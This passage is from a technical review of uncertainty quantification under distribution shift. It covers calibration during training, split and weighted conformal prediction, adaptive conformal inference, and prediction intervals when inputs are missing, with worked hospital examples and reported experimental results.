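- **Hard shift:** five datasets required extrapolation, for instance to concrete older than any in the training set. The other two changed the conditions: a new fault in the jet engines, and winter for the air-quality sensor.

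The researchers repeated every experiment five times and tuned all methods on source data only, as an engineer would have to before using a model. The neural networks were small, with two hidden layers, and were trained on at most 3,000 rows, so the results may not carry over to large image models. The target coverage for all intervals was 95%. The table shows the average coverage over the seven datasets for six of the methods.

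| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Bayesian neural network, with a distribution over each weight | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Network that predicts the interval's limits directly | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| NGBoost, a boosted-tree method | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

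Under soft shift, average coverage looks tolerable, but coverage is lower in some subgroups. The deep ensemble covered 91% of cases overall and 81% in its worst subgroup. For three of the datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shifted variable itself, so the failures were concentrated among the cases furthest from the training data. Under hard shift, average coverage for the 11 methods that always give an interval was between 0.40 and 0.75. Some of these were conformal methods, whose guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. The researchers detected no consistent ranking of the methods by interval quality, although with only seven datasets they could easily have missed a modest difference.

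Coverage was lower under extrapolation than under changed conditions, averaging 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the other two. In the heating dataset, for example, the models were trained on buildings whose glazing covered up to 25% of the floor area and had to predict heating needs at 40%. Actual needs at 40% averaged 25.4 kWh/m². Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%, because a tree predicts the same value for every input beyond its last split. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. The Gaussian process reverted towards the overall average, predicting 21.9, but with a wider interval.

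Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's intervals were too narrow, but their widths still had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the size of the errors, so the ensemble usually gave wider intervals to worse predictions. With some labelled data from the new conditions, an engineer could perhaps restore coverage by multiplying all the widths by a common factor. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor learned on source data would work.

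Gaussian processes widened their intervals more readily, but how much depended on the kernel, the function that sets how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance. With the default kernel on data from a ship's gas turbine, coverage was 100%, but the intervals were twice as wide as the target's full range, too wide to be useful. Choosing the kernel on source data reduced coverage on the turbine data to 80% but raised it on the heating data from 8% to 48%. Overall, improvements found while tuning on source data predicted improvements without shift and under soft shift (rank correlations of 0.33 and 0.40), but not under hard shift (0.04). Source data lack the information needed to choose between methods for regions they do not cover.

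### Preserving uncertainty during training

The methods above mostly correct a network after it has become overconfident. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tried to prevent overconfidence during training. They noticed that calibration is often best well before training ends. In one image network, the ECE was lowest after 60 of 200 passes through the training data (epochs). Later epochs improved accuracy slightly, while the network became nearly as confident about ambiguous images as about clear ones.

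Their method, Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration, begins by training the network normally and saving the copy with the best calibration on validation data. Training then proceeds with two extra penalties. One grows when the current probabilities depart from those of the early copy. If the early copy gave a blurred picture a 0.70 chance of being a cat and 0.30 of being a dog, moving to 0.80 and 0.20 costs 0.03, but moving to 0.99 and 0.01 costs 0.78. The other penalty uses the early copy's features. It computes an average set of features for each class, converts the similarity between an image and these averages into probabilities, and penalises departures from them. The full loss is

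$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha L_{\text{early}}+\beta L_{\text{prototype}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and the recommended weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0.1 and 0.3. The cost is an additional, shorter training phase and validation data for choosing the early copy. Predictions take no longer than before.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the method lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a standard image network from 0.092 to 0.013 and raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.7%. To test the method under shift, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on easy science questions and tested it on harder ones. The ECE was 0.0925, compared with 0.1825 after ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy also fell, from 79.81% to 77.59%. On a set of common-sense questions, the ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.125 and accuracy rose by about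 one percentage point. The method also gave lower errors than most competing methods on images with artificial noise, blur and other corruptions.

Halving the error on the harder questions still leaves an average gap of nine percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The early copy learns from the same training data as the final network, so it contains no information about a new hospital or a changed disease. It preserves a general tendency toward lower confidence on ambiguous cases. The main comparisons also leave out temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues found that differences between training losses largely disappeared after calibration, so the early copy's advantage might also shrink if the competing methods used a suitable temperature.

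## Can prediction intervals keep their guarantee when the data shift?

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds for any model, even a bad one, but only while new cases resemble the old ones. After a shift, reweighting the model's past errors can restore coverage if the shift affects only the inputs and the user can work out how they changed. Otherwise, the user needs outcomes from the new conditions.

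### From past errors to an interval

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Run it on $n$ further cases, the calibration set, and give each a score. The usual score is the absolute error, $|y-\hat\mu(x)|$, where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the prediction.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, with $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. Here $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage, and the brackets mean rounding up.
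4. For a new case, output the interval $\hat\mu(x)\pm q$.

Suppose a model predicts days in hospital, and its errors on nine calibration patients are 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 days. For a target of 80%, $k$ is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is 8 days. A patient with a predicted stay of 12 days gets an interval from 4 to 20 days.

The formula uses $n+1$ because the new patient counts as a tenth case. This correction matters most for small calibration sets. Nine patients are too few to support a 95% guarantee, because $k$ would be 10 and there are only nine scores, which makes the threshold infinite.

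When the scores are absolute errors, every interval has the same width. Conformalised quantile regression instead starts from a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit for each case, so the widths can differ between easy and hard cases. The score is how far the true value falls outside these limits, and the threshold widens or narrows all the predicted intervals by the same amount.

### Why the guarantee holds, and for whom

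The proof set out in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) relies only on the rank of the new case's score. It assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

Ignoring ties, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 when combined with the nine calibration scores. The interval contains the true stay exactly when the new score is no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration score. This is the same as having a rank of 8 or lower among all ten, so the probability is 8 in 10. In general, coverage lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The argument uses no property of the model, so it applies to both deep networks and linear regression, although a poor model has larger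 errors and therefore wider intervals.

Exchangeability can fail even without a shift. In the jet-engine data of Lawal and colleagues, each engine contributes many rows. When they drew the calibration rows at random, the model had already trained on other rows from the same engines, so its calibration errors were too small. Split conformal intervals with a target of 95% covered 90% of cases from new engines, and 78% in the worst band of remaining engine life. Holding out whole engines raised coverage to 96% and 90% but made the intervals about a third wider. A hospital with several records per patient would likewise have to keep all of a patient's records together when holding out calibration data.

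The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with any particular set may fall below the target. For a target of 80%, the standard deviation of coverage across sets is about 12 percentage points with nine calibration scores and about 1.3 points with 999.

The guarantee also averages over cases. If intervals cover 90% of the 80% of patients with simple conditions, but only 40% of the 20% with complex conditions, overall coverage is 80%. Coverage could also be below average for a group whose laboratory values are often missing. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every input under every data distribution unless its intervals have infinite expected length.

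When the data shift, this unevenness becomes a loss of coverage. If the hospital opens a ward for complex cases only, coverage there is 40%, even though the model and the patients of each type are the same. The new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take each rank, and it falls in one of the top two places 60% of the time instead of 20%.

### Reweighting the calibration scores

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, corrects for a change in the mix of inputs. It gives each calibration case a weight $w(x)$ equal to the density ratio, which is how common such an input is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old. A weight of 3 means that such patients are now three times as common. Each score then counts for a share

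$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x_{\text{new}})}$$

of the total, and the threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach $1-\alpha$. The new case's own share counts as an infinite score, because its error is unknown.

In the example, suppose the patients with errors of 1 to 5 days each have weight 1, while those with errors of 6 to 9 days and the new patient each have weight 3. The weights total 5 + 12 + 3 = 20, and 80% of that is 16. The errors up to 8 days have a combined weight of only 14. Including the 9-day error brings it to 17, so the threshold rises from 8 to 9 days.

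The weighting works by a modified version of the rank argument. Suppose all ten records are known, but not which one belongs to the new patient. If the cases are exchangeable, each record has a one in ten chance of being the new patient's. After the shift, a record with a density ratio of 3 is three times as likely to be the new patient's as a record with a ratio of 1, and the weights match these probabilities.

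The proof assumes that the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same, that the user knows the density ratio up to a constant factor, and that every kind of input in the new data could also have occurred in the old data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same method to label shift, with weights that compare how common each outcome is in the old and new data.

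In practice, users must estimate the density ratio, often by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a 0.75 probability of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The method requires inputs from the new setting but not their outcomes.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using linear regression with five features. They created a shift by resampling the test cases and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary split conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, while weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true density ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. The test conditions favoured the method because there were few features and one of the two classifiers used to estimate the ratio, a logistic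 regression, could represent the artificial shift exactly.

Weighting also makes the threshold less stable, because the threshold then depends mostly on the heavily weighted cases. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, roughly measures this loss. In the hospital example it is 17²/41, or about seven, compared with the nine actual scores.

### Coverage under real shifts

Some of the largest failures occur when a model is used on data from another source. *SteelAgent* (2026) predicts the tensile strength of steel with boosted trees and conformalised quantile regression. On test data from a source the model had never seen, coverage was about 38%, which is 52.4 percentage points below the 90% target.

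Lawal and colleagues tested four conformal methods on their seven engineering datasets, with a target coverage of 95%. Three used boosted trees and one used a Gaussian process. Their neural networks had no conformal correction, so these results don't show how much coverage a conformalised deep network would lose. The table gives the average coverage, with interval widths as a share of the target variable's full range.

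| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformalised quantile regression, finite intervals only | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.36 |

Under soft shift, where old and new inputs overlap, weighting worked as the theory predicts. On the six datasets with a comparable soft shift, it raised average coverage from 0.91 to 0.95 and worst-subgroup coverage from 0.83 to 0.92.

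Under hard shift, the weighted method gave an infinite interval for 85% of cases. This happens when the new case's weight is too large relative to the calibration weights. If the new hospital patient had a weight of 5 instead of 3, the nine scores would hold 17 of 22 parts of the total, or 77%, so no finite score could reach the 80% target. An infinite interval gives the user no range, but it indicates that the calibration data contain too little about such a case. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, 98% of the intervals were infinite. The unweighted methods gave finite intervals there, but on the heating data the tree-based ones covered at most 4% of cases.

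The few finite intervals under hard shift were not always reliable. For old concrete, the method gave finite intervals in only 3% of cases, about eight per run, and these contained the true value 67% of the time. Finite intervals covered 97% of true values for jet engines with a new fault and 95% for the air-quality sensor in winter. The theory does not guarantee this coverage, because weights computed from inputs cannot correct for a concept shift.

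### Wrong weights and empty regions

Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact density ratio for the soft shifts, so they compared it with the estimated one. The exact weights gave slightly more infinite intervals (28% of cases against 26%) and about the same coverage of the remaining cases (0.94 against 0.95). The limiting factor was the amount of relevant calibration data. Infinite intervals were common on the three datasets with effective sample sizes of 7, 12 and 38, and rare on the four with effective sample sizes above 120. But the researchers had chosen a smooth shift along one variable, and the ratio may be much harder to estimate for a shift in images or full patient records.

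If the estimated weights are wrong, coverage can fall below the target. Suppose complex patients were 10% of the old data and are 30% of the new, but the weights imply 20%. With plenty of calibration data and a target of 90%, the method might choose a threshold that covers every simple patient and half of the complex ones, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. True coverage would then be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

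*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) cites a result by Lei and Candès that coverage falls by at most the average absolute error of the weights. In the example that average is 0.20, so the result guarantees only 70% coverage. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) gives a finer bound, whose main term is the weight error multiplied by half of the largest difference in miss rates between inputs. At the threshold in the example, this is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, which equals the actual loss of coverage. If the score were equally likely to exceed the threshold for simple and complex patients, wrong weights would not reduce coverage. Scores that adapt to the difficulty of each case therefore protect against errors in the density ratio.

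Lou and Luo's bound also has terms for the limited size of the calibration set and for changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. In their experiments, methods that ignored the shift missed their target more often as the calibration set grew, because more data from before the shift only give a more precise estimate of the old error rate.

The classifier with the best overall weights therefore need not give the best coverage. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies a method that fixes the number of answers in a set and estimates how often such sets miss the true answer. Under mild conditions, the estimated weights affect this miss rate only through the share of total weight on calibration cases the sets missed, so a classifier with a lower average error can still produce a worse estimate. On two shifted versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs,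 the paper calls the assumed density ratio at best an approximation.

Regions that are nearly absent from the calibration data cause problems even when the density ratio is known exactly. Wang and Goel analyse a case in which most new inputs follow the old distribution and a small share comes from one rare region. Suppose that share is 10% and the region held 0.1% of the old inputs. The density ratio is then about 101 inside the region and 0.9 outside. A calibration set of 500 cases has a 61% chance of containing none from the region. If it contains exactly one, that case carries 18% of the calibration weight, and its error alone can set the threshold for a 90% interval.

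Estimating the ratios adds to the problem. Wang and Goel note that standard estimators tend to overstate the ratio in regions with few or no old inputs. In the wing-noise experiment, a random forest sometimes estimated the probability that an input was new as exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues prevented this by keeping the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

Wang and Goel instead cap the weights while estimating them, then raise the coverage target to compensate. With a cap of 10 in the example above, the average weight falls from 1 to 0.91, so coverage could be up to 9 points too low. The user would have to raise the target from 90% to about 99% and accept wider intervals. The number of calibration cases needed depends on the cap instead of the extreme ratios. Wang and Goel report more stable coverage than with uncapped weights on synthetic data and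 on wildlife camera images.

A large maximum ratio is not always so harmful. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. The ratio must average 1, so that region is tiny and the effective sample size falls by less than a quarter. Yet bounds that scale with the maximum are as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

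### A bound on the loss when cases are not exchangeable

When no one can specify the shift, it is still possible to limit the damage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data. Recent cases, for example, might get more weight than old ones. They prove that

$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(R(Z),R(Z^i)\bigr),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_n+1}$$

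Here $Z$ is the full sequence of cases, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped, and $R$ lists the model's errors. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the sequence's distribution, so the loss is zero. For independent cases, the loss is at most twice the weighted sum of the distances between each old case's distribution and the new one's.

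Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, 49 old and 50 recent. The distance to the new case's distribution is 0.20 for the old cases and 0.02 for the recent ones. With equal weights, the coverage loss is at most 2 × (49 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.02)/100 = 0.22, so intervals with a 90% target are guaranteed only 68% coverage. Giving the old cases a weight of zero lowers the maximum loss to 0.04 and raises the guarantee to 86%, but leaves only 50 cases for calibration. Giving every case a weight of zero would eliminate the loss but make every interval infinite.

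The bound covers any kind of shift, including a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. If no shift has occurred, the full guarantee still holds, unlike with weighting by an estimated density ratio. However, the user rarely knows the distances, so the bound is mainly a guide to choosing weights. It also does not indicate whether coverage will be too low or too high. Barber and colleagues point out that coverage may fall if outcomes become more variable and exceed the target if they become less so. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it.

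### Adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive

If the true outcome becomes known after each prediction, the method can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a working value $\alpha_t$ and update it after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

The term $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 0.10 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so $\alpha_t$ settles only when about one interval in ten misses.

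Gibbs and Candès prove, with no assumption about how the data change, that after $T$ cases the observed miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

With the values above and a starting value of 0.10, this is 181/$T$. The guarantee still allows a miss rate of 28% after 1,000 cases and 12% after 10,000.

Achieving the target coverage exactly over the long run does not guarantee that coverage for a particular patient. A method that gave nine patients infinite intervals and the tenth an empty one would reach 90% coverage without providing any information. In practice, coverage may be too low in winter and too high in summer, or too high for simple patients and too low for complex ones. If $\alpha_t$ drops below zero after a run of misses, the next interval is infinite.

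The step size determines how quickly the intervals recover after a shift. Suppose a shift causes half of the intervals to miss, and the right value of $\alpha_t$ is now 0.01. With a step size of 0.005, $\alpha_t$ at first falls by 0.002 per case on average. At that rate the correction would take 45 cases, but it takes longer because the fall slows as misses become rarer. A larger step size speeds up the correction but makes the interval widths fluctuate. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address the choice of step size.

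Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, using a standard statistical forecasting model rather than a deep network. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because fixed intervals clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, fixed intervals lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of adaptive intervals, averaged over two years, stayed near the 90% target. The method suits share prices because each outcome is known the next day. For a model that predicts five-year survival, corrections would come far too late. For the air-quality sensor, a reference instrument could supply true values every hour, but Lawal and colleagues leave open how many of them an adaptive method would need to restore coverage after the change of season.

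## How should uncertainty grow when an input is missing?

A missing input should widen a prediction interval, or lower a classifier's confidence, by as much as knowing its value would have reduced the uncertainty left by the other inputs. Uncertainty should grow little if the other features almost determine the missing one, and a lot if the missing feature is the most informative. Most networks do not do this by default, because the missing value has usually been replaced with an ordinary number before the input reaches them.

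### Why almost any filled-in value can support the best prediction

Impute-then-predict means filling in the missing values and then running an ordinary model. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with unlimited data, the accuracy of the filled-in values need not limit the accuracy of the predictions. The proof assumes that the features vary continuously and that the outcome is a function of the complete features plus noise, which averages zero whatever the observed values and the mask. Then, for almost every smooth rule that fills gaps from the observed values, a sufficiently flexible model trained on the filled-in data approaches the lowest possible squared error. The result holds for MCAR, MAR and MNAR gaps in any number of features.

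The proof works because the mask can still be recovered from the filled-in data. If an input has two features and the rule replaces a missing second feature with 0, all patients without that feature lie on the line $x_2=0$. A continuous measurement is almost never exactly 0, so a flexible model can learn one function for the line and another for the rest of the plane, just as if it had received the mask. This fails only in special cases, such as a rule that fills in whichever feature is missing with the value of the other. Both groups of patients then lie on the line $x_1=x_2$, and no model can separate them. Rounding causes the same problem in practice. If a laboratory reports lactate to one decimal place, many measured values equal the median exactly, and a model cannot distinguish them from gaps filled with the median.

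The best prediction function can also be very hard to learn. Suppose the outcome is $x^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. If a patient's $x$ is missing, the best guess for it is 0, but the best prediction of the outcome is 1, the average of $x^2$. If $x$ is measured and close to 0, the best prediction is close to 0. A model that receives 0 in place of missing values must therefore jump from 0 to 1 at that single point. Le Morvan and colleagues show that such jumps are generally necessary even when each missing value is replaced with its best guess, although linear functions are an exception. In their simulations, a network that learned imputation and prediction together was more accurate than procedures that did them separately.

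### How wide the interval should be

Zaffran and colleagues derived the ideal width for a linear model, $Y=\beta^\top X+\varepsilon$, with normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and features that are normally distributed within each mask. One can split the sum into an observed and a missing part:

$$Y=\beta_{\text{obs}}^\top X_{\text{obs}}+\beta_{\text{mis}}^\top X_{\text{mis}}+\varepsilon$$

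Once the observed values and the mask $m$ are known, the first term is fixed. The other two are normal and independent of each other, so their variances add up. A normal variable lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time, and the narrowest 90% interval therefore has the width

$$L(m)=2\times1.645\,\sqrt{\beta_{\text{mis}}^\top\Sigma_{\text{mis}|\text{obs}}\,\beta_{\text{mis}}+\sigma^2}$$

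where $\Sigma_{\text{mis}|\text{obs}}$ is the covariance of the missing features given the observed ones. The width depends only on which features are missing, even though the noise is the same for everyone.

For example, suppose the severity of an illness is scored as $Y=X_1+2X_2+\varepsilon$, where $X_1$ is a patient's blood pressure and $X_2$ is their lactate level, both rescaled. $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

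| Missing | Remaining variance | Narrowest 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3.29 |
| $X_1$ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4.65 |
| $X_2$ | 4 + 1 = 5 | 7.36 |
| Both | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | 8.06 |

An interval's width should depend on which inputs are missing, not just how many, because a missing lactate value ($X_2$) adds far more uncertainty than a missing blood pressure value ($X_1$). An interval of width 4.65 is right for patients without $X_1$ but covers the outcome for only about 70% of patients without $X_2$.

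The width also depends on the correlation between the features. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, blood pressure carries much of the same information as lactate, so the width without $X_2$ falls from 7.36 to 5.14. Without either feature, the width rises to 9.98 because high values now tend to occur together.

A missing input does not always add uncertainty. If doctors skip the lactate test only for clearly stable patients, outcomes may vary less among those patients than among the rest. In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) examined several formal versions of the idea that uncertainty grows as more inputs are missing. The conditions they identify for it to hold include that values are missing completely at random (MCAR) and that the mask carries no information about the outcome once the complete features are known.

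### Why coverage can be right on average and wrong for some masks

In the example, filling a missing $X_2$ with its average of 0 gives the best prediction, $X_1$, without the mask. But a patient whose lactate is missing then has almost the same input as one whose measured lactate is close to 0, even though the first needs an interval 7.36 wide and the second needs one 3.29 wide. A model that learned its widths from complete records would use 3.29 for both and would cover only 54% of the patients without a lactate result.

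With unlimited data, a model that predicts the interval's limits could learn this difference too. Zaffran and colleagues extended the result on impute-then-predict from average outcomes to quantiles, the values below which a given share of outcomes falls. The failures they observed therefore come from limited data and functions that are hard to learn.

The problem remains under conformal prediction, because its coverage guarantee is an average over all patients. If the imputation treats all rows alike, the filled-in rows remain exchangeable, and split conformal intervals reach their target coverage under any missingness mechanism. Suppose each feature in the example is missing for 20% of patients, independently of everything else. With a large calibration set, conformal prediction based on absolute errors would give every patient an interval about 4.47 wide. These intervals cover 90% of patients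 overall, but coverage is 97% for patients with nothing missing, 89% for those missing only $X_1$, 68% for those missing only $X_2$ and 64% for those missing both. They are also wider on average than the ideal intervals, whose average width is 4.35.

*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured the same pattern on simulated data with ten features, using quantile forests (ensembles of decision trees). Ordinary conformal intervals on imputed data covered 90.6% of cases overall, but coverage was below 90% for more than 100 of the 1,024 masks and 61.8% for the worst one.

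What such patients need is mask-conditional validity, meaning coverage that reaches the target for each mask:

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X,m)\mid M=m\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every mask } m$$

Fairness is one reason to make prediction intervals equally reliable whichever inputs are missing. A patient whose reading is lost because a device failed at random should not receive an interval that is less likely to contain the true value. When hospitals record different tests, the pattern of missing inputs can also reveal which hospital a patient attended, and therefore indicate the patient's neighbourhood and its income level.

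### Mask inputs, random masking and multiple imputation

Three common methods make a network's own uncertainty respond to missing inputs. The first gives the network the mask as an extra input, the second deletes random features during training so that the network learns from many masks, and the third averages the network's predictions over multiple imputations. These methods can be equally accurate but differ greatly in calibration.

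Suppose a network trained on complete records predicts whether the severity score $Y$ will be above 0. One patient has $X_1=2$ and no lactate result. If the missing value is replaced with 0, the network gives a probability of 0.98. If lactate is missing at random, the correct probability is 0.81, because the unknown lactate could easily lower the score. Both probabilities give the same yes-or-no prediction, so accuracy does not reveal the error.

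Now suppose doctors skip the test for patients who look well, and the unmeasured lactate values average −1 instead of 0, with the same spread. The correct probability is then 0.50. The table shows what each approach would give with ample data. The random masking result is for training data in which half of the gaps are artificial.

| Approach | Gap at random (correct: 0.81) | Test skipped for healthier patients (correct: 0.50) |
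|---|---|---|
| Average value in the gap, network trained on complete records | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Multiple imputation from measured patients | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mask as an input | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Mask as an input, plus random masking | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Multiple imputation is correct when its draws come from the right distribution. An interval must also include the noise in the outcome, in addition to the spread of the predictions. Without $X_2$, the spread alone would give an interval of width 6.58 that covers 86% of cases instead of 90%. The mask input can capture the doctors' judgement, but random masking weakens this signal because artificial gaps don't reflect that judgement.

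The example assumes enough data to learn each mask, but in practice mask inputs work less well because there is too little. Zaffran and colleagues trained neural networks to predict interval limits from ten simulated features, each missing 20% of the time, with the mask as an extra input. With 500 training cases and 250 calibration cases, the interval widths hardly changed as more features went missing, and coverage fell. Coverage for individual masks was worse without the mask as an input and improved with more training data. It was worst when only the fourth feature was observed. At these missing rates, that mask occurs about once in 2.4 million cases, so a network would have to infer the right width from other masks.

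Random masking can supply the missing examples, but it causes the dilution described above. *R-miss-tastic* (2019), a guide to methods for missing values, notes that multiple imputation can predict better than filling in the mean when data are scarce, although that comparison concerns only accuracy. The problem is easier when whole sensors or scans are missing. A system with three sources that are each either present or absent has only eight masks, and a hospital may have enough patients to check calibration for each one.

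### Deleting the same features from the calibration cases

With many masks, separate calibration is impossible, because most masks have no calibration cases. The missing data augmentation of Zaffran and colleagues manufactures the necessary cases by deleting values from patients who have them. Training stays as it was. The exact form then handles a new patient in four steps:

1. Keep the calibration patients who have every feature that the new patient has.
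2. Delete from their records any further features that the new patient lacks, so that all the masks match.
3. Fill in the gaps, run the model and compute the scores as usual.
4. Use the threshold from these scores for the new patient's interval.

For a patient with no lactate measurement, the method would delete other patients' lactate values and measure how wrong the model becomes without them. In the example above, the intervals for patients missing lactate would widen towards 7.36.

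Zaffran and colleagues prove that this gives mask-conditional validity if the cases are exchangeable, the values are missing completely at random (MCAR), and the mask is independent of the outcome given the complete features. As in split conformal prediction, coverage can slightly exceed the target, but here the excess depends on the number of cases kept.

The number of calibration cases kept can be small. If each feature is independently missing 20% of the time, the share kept for a new patient with $k$ observed features is $0.8^k$. That is 11% for ten observed features and about five in a million for all 55 variables of a ward model. Calibration is therefore hardest for the patients with the most complete records.

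The nested form keeps every calibration case:

1. Give each calibration case a combined mask, which covers the features missing from its own record and those missing from the new patient's.
2. Compute its score with that mask.
3. Apply the same combined mask to the new patient for a moment, predict the interval's limits, and widen them by the score.
4. This produces one lower and one upper limit per calibration case. For a 90% target, take roughly the 10th percentile of the lower limits and the 90th percentile of the upper ones.

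The intervals are often too wide because the method predicts for the new patient using fewer features than are available. The proof also assumes that outcomes spread out further as more features go missing, and it covers only a slightly modified version of the algorithm. The 2024 paper combines the two forms into CP-MDA-Nested*, which can keep any subset of the calibration cases. Fan and colleagues describe its proven coverage for each mask as $1-2\alpha$, or 80% for a 90% target, though measured coverage is usually much higher.

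Kong, Liu and Yang (2025) refine the exact form in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*. Their non-exchangeable method keeps and trims the same calibration cases, but gives full weight to those whose original mask matched the new patient's and gives the others less weight the further they are from the new patient. Their localised method also estimates how large the errors usually are for similar patients. The paper replaces the condition on the mask with a milder one, that for a given set of observed values, the outcome has the same distribution whether or not the remaining features were recorded. This condition can hold even for some MNAR gaps, but the theorems on mask-conditional validity still assume MCAR. The proof for the non-exchangeable method also treats the weights as fixed in advance, although they depend on the new patient's data, so the experiments are stronger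 evidence than the proof.

Those experiments used neural networks trained on 500 simulated cases with three correlated features, each missing 20% of the time. The table gives coverage, with average width in brackets.

| Method | All cases | Nothing missing | Second feature missing | First and second missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 0.89 (4.21) | 0.94 (4.21) | 0.77 (4.21) | 0.65 (4.21) |
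| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.90 (4.34) | 0.94 (4.34) | 0.79 (4.35) | 0.66 (4.33) |
| Exact augmentation | 0.90 (4.37) | 0.89 (3.78) | 0.89 (5.67) | 0.90 (7.40) |
| Nested augmentation | 0.99 (6.94) | 0.98 (5.95) | 0.99 (8.54) | 1.00 (11.31) |
| Non-exchangeable | 0.90 (4.32) | 0.90 (3.65) | 0.90 (5.87) | 0.92 (7.78) |
| Localised | 0.90 (4.26) | 0.90 (3.60) | 0.90 (5.79) | 0.91 (7.62) |

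On average, the exact form's intervals are almost no wider than those from conformalised quantile regression, but they are narrower for patients who need less width and wider for those who need more. The ideal-width formula gives minimum widths of 3.29, 4.83 and 6.10 for the last three columns, so part of the excess width comes from networks that had not learned the best predictions.

Zaffran and colleagues also tested clinical data with real missing values. They trained networks on 28,855 severely injured patients to predict platelet levels on arrival at hospital, which help doctors anticipate a transfusion. The seven features had between 0% and 24% of their values missing. For masks with more than 200 patients, both forms of augmentation brought coverage closer to 90% than conformalised quantile regression did, with shorter intervals. Without augmentation, coverage was below 90% even for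 patients with complete records.

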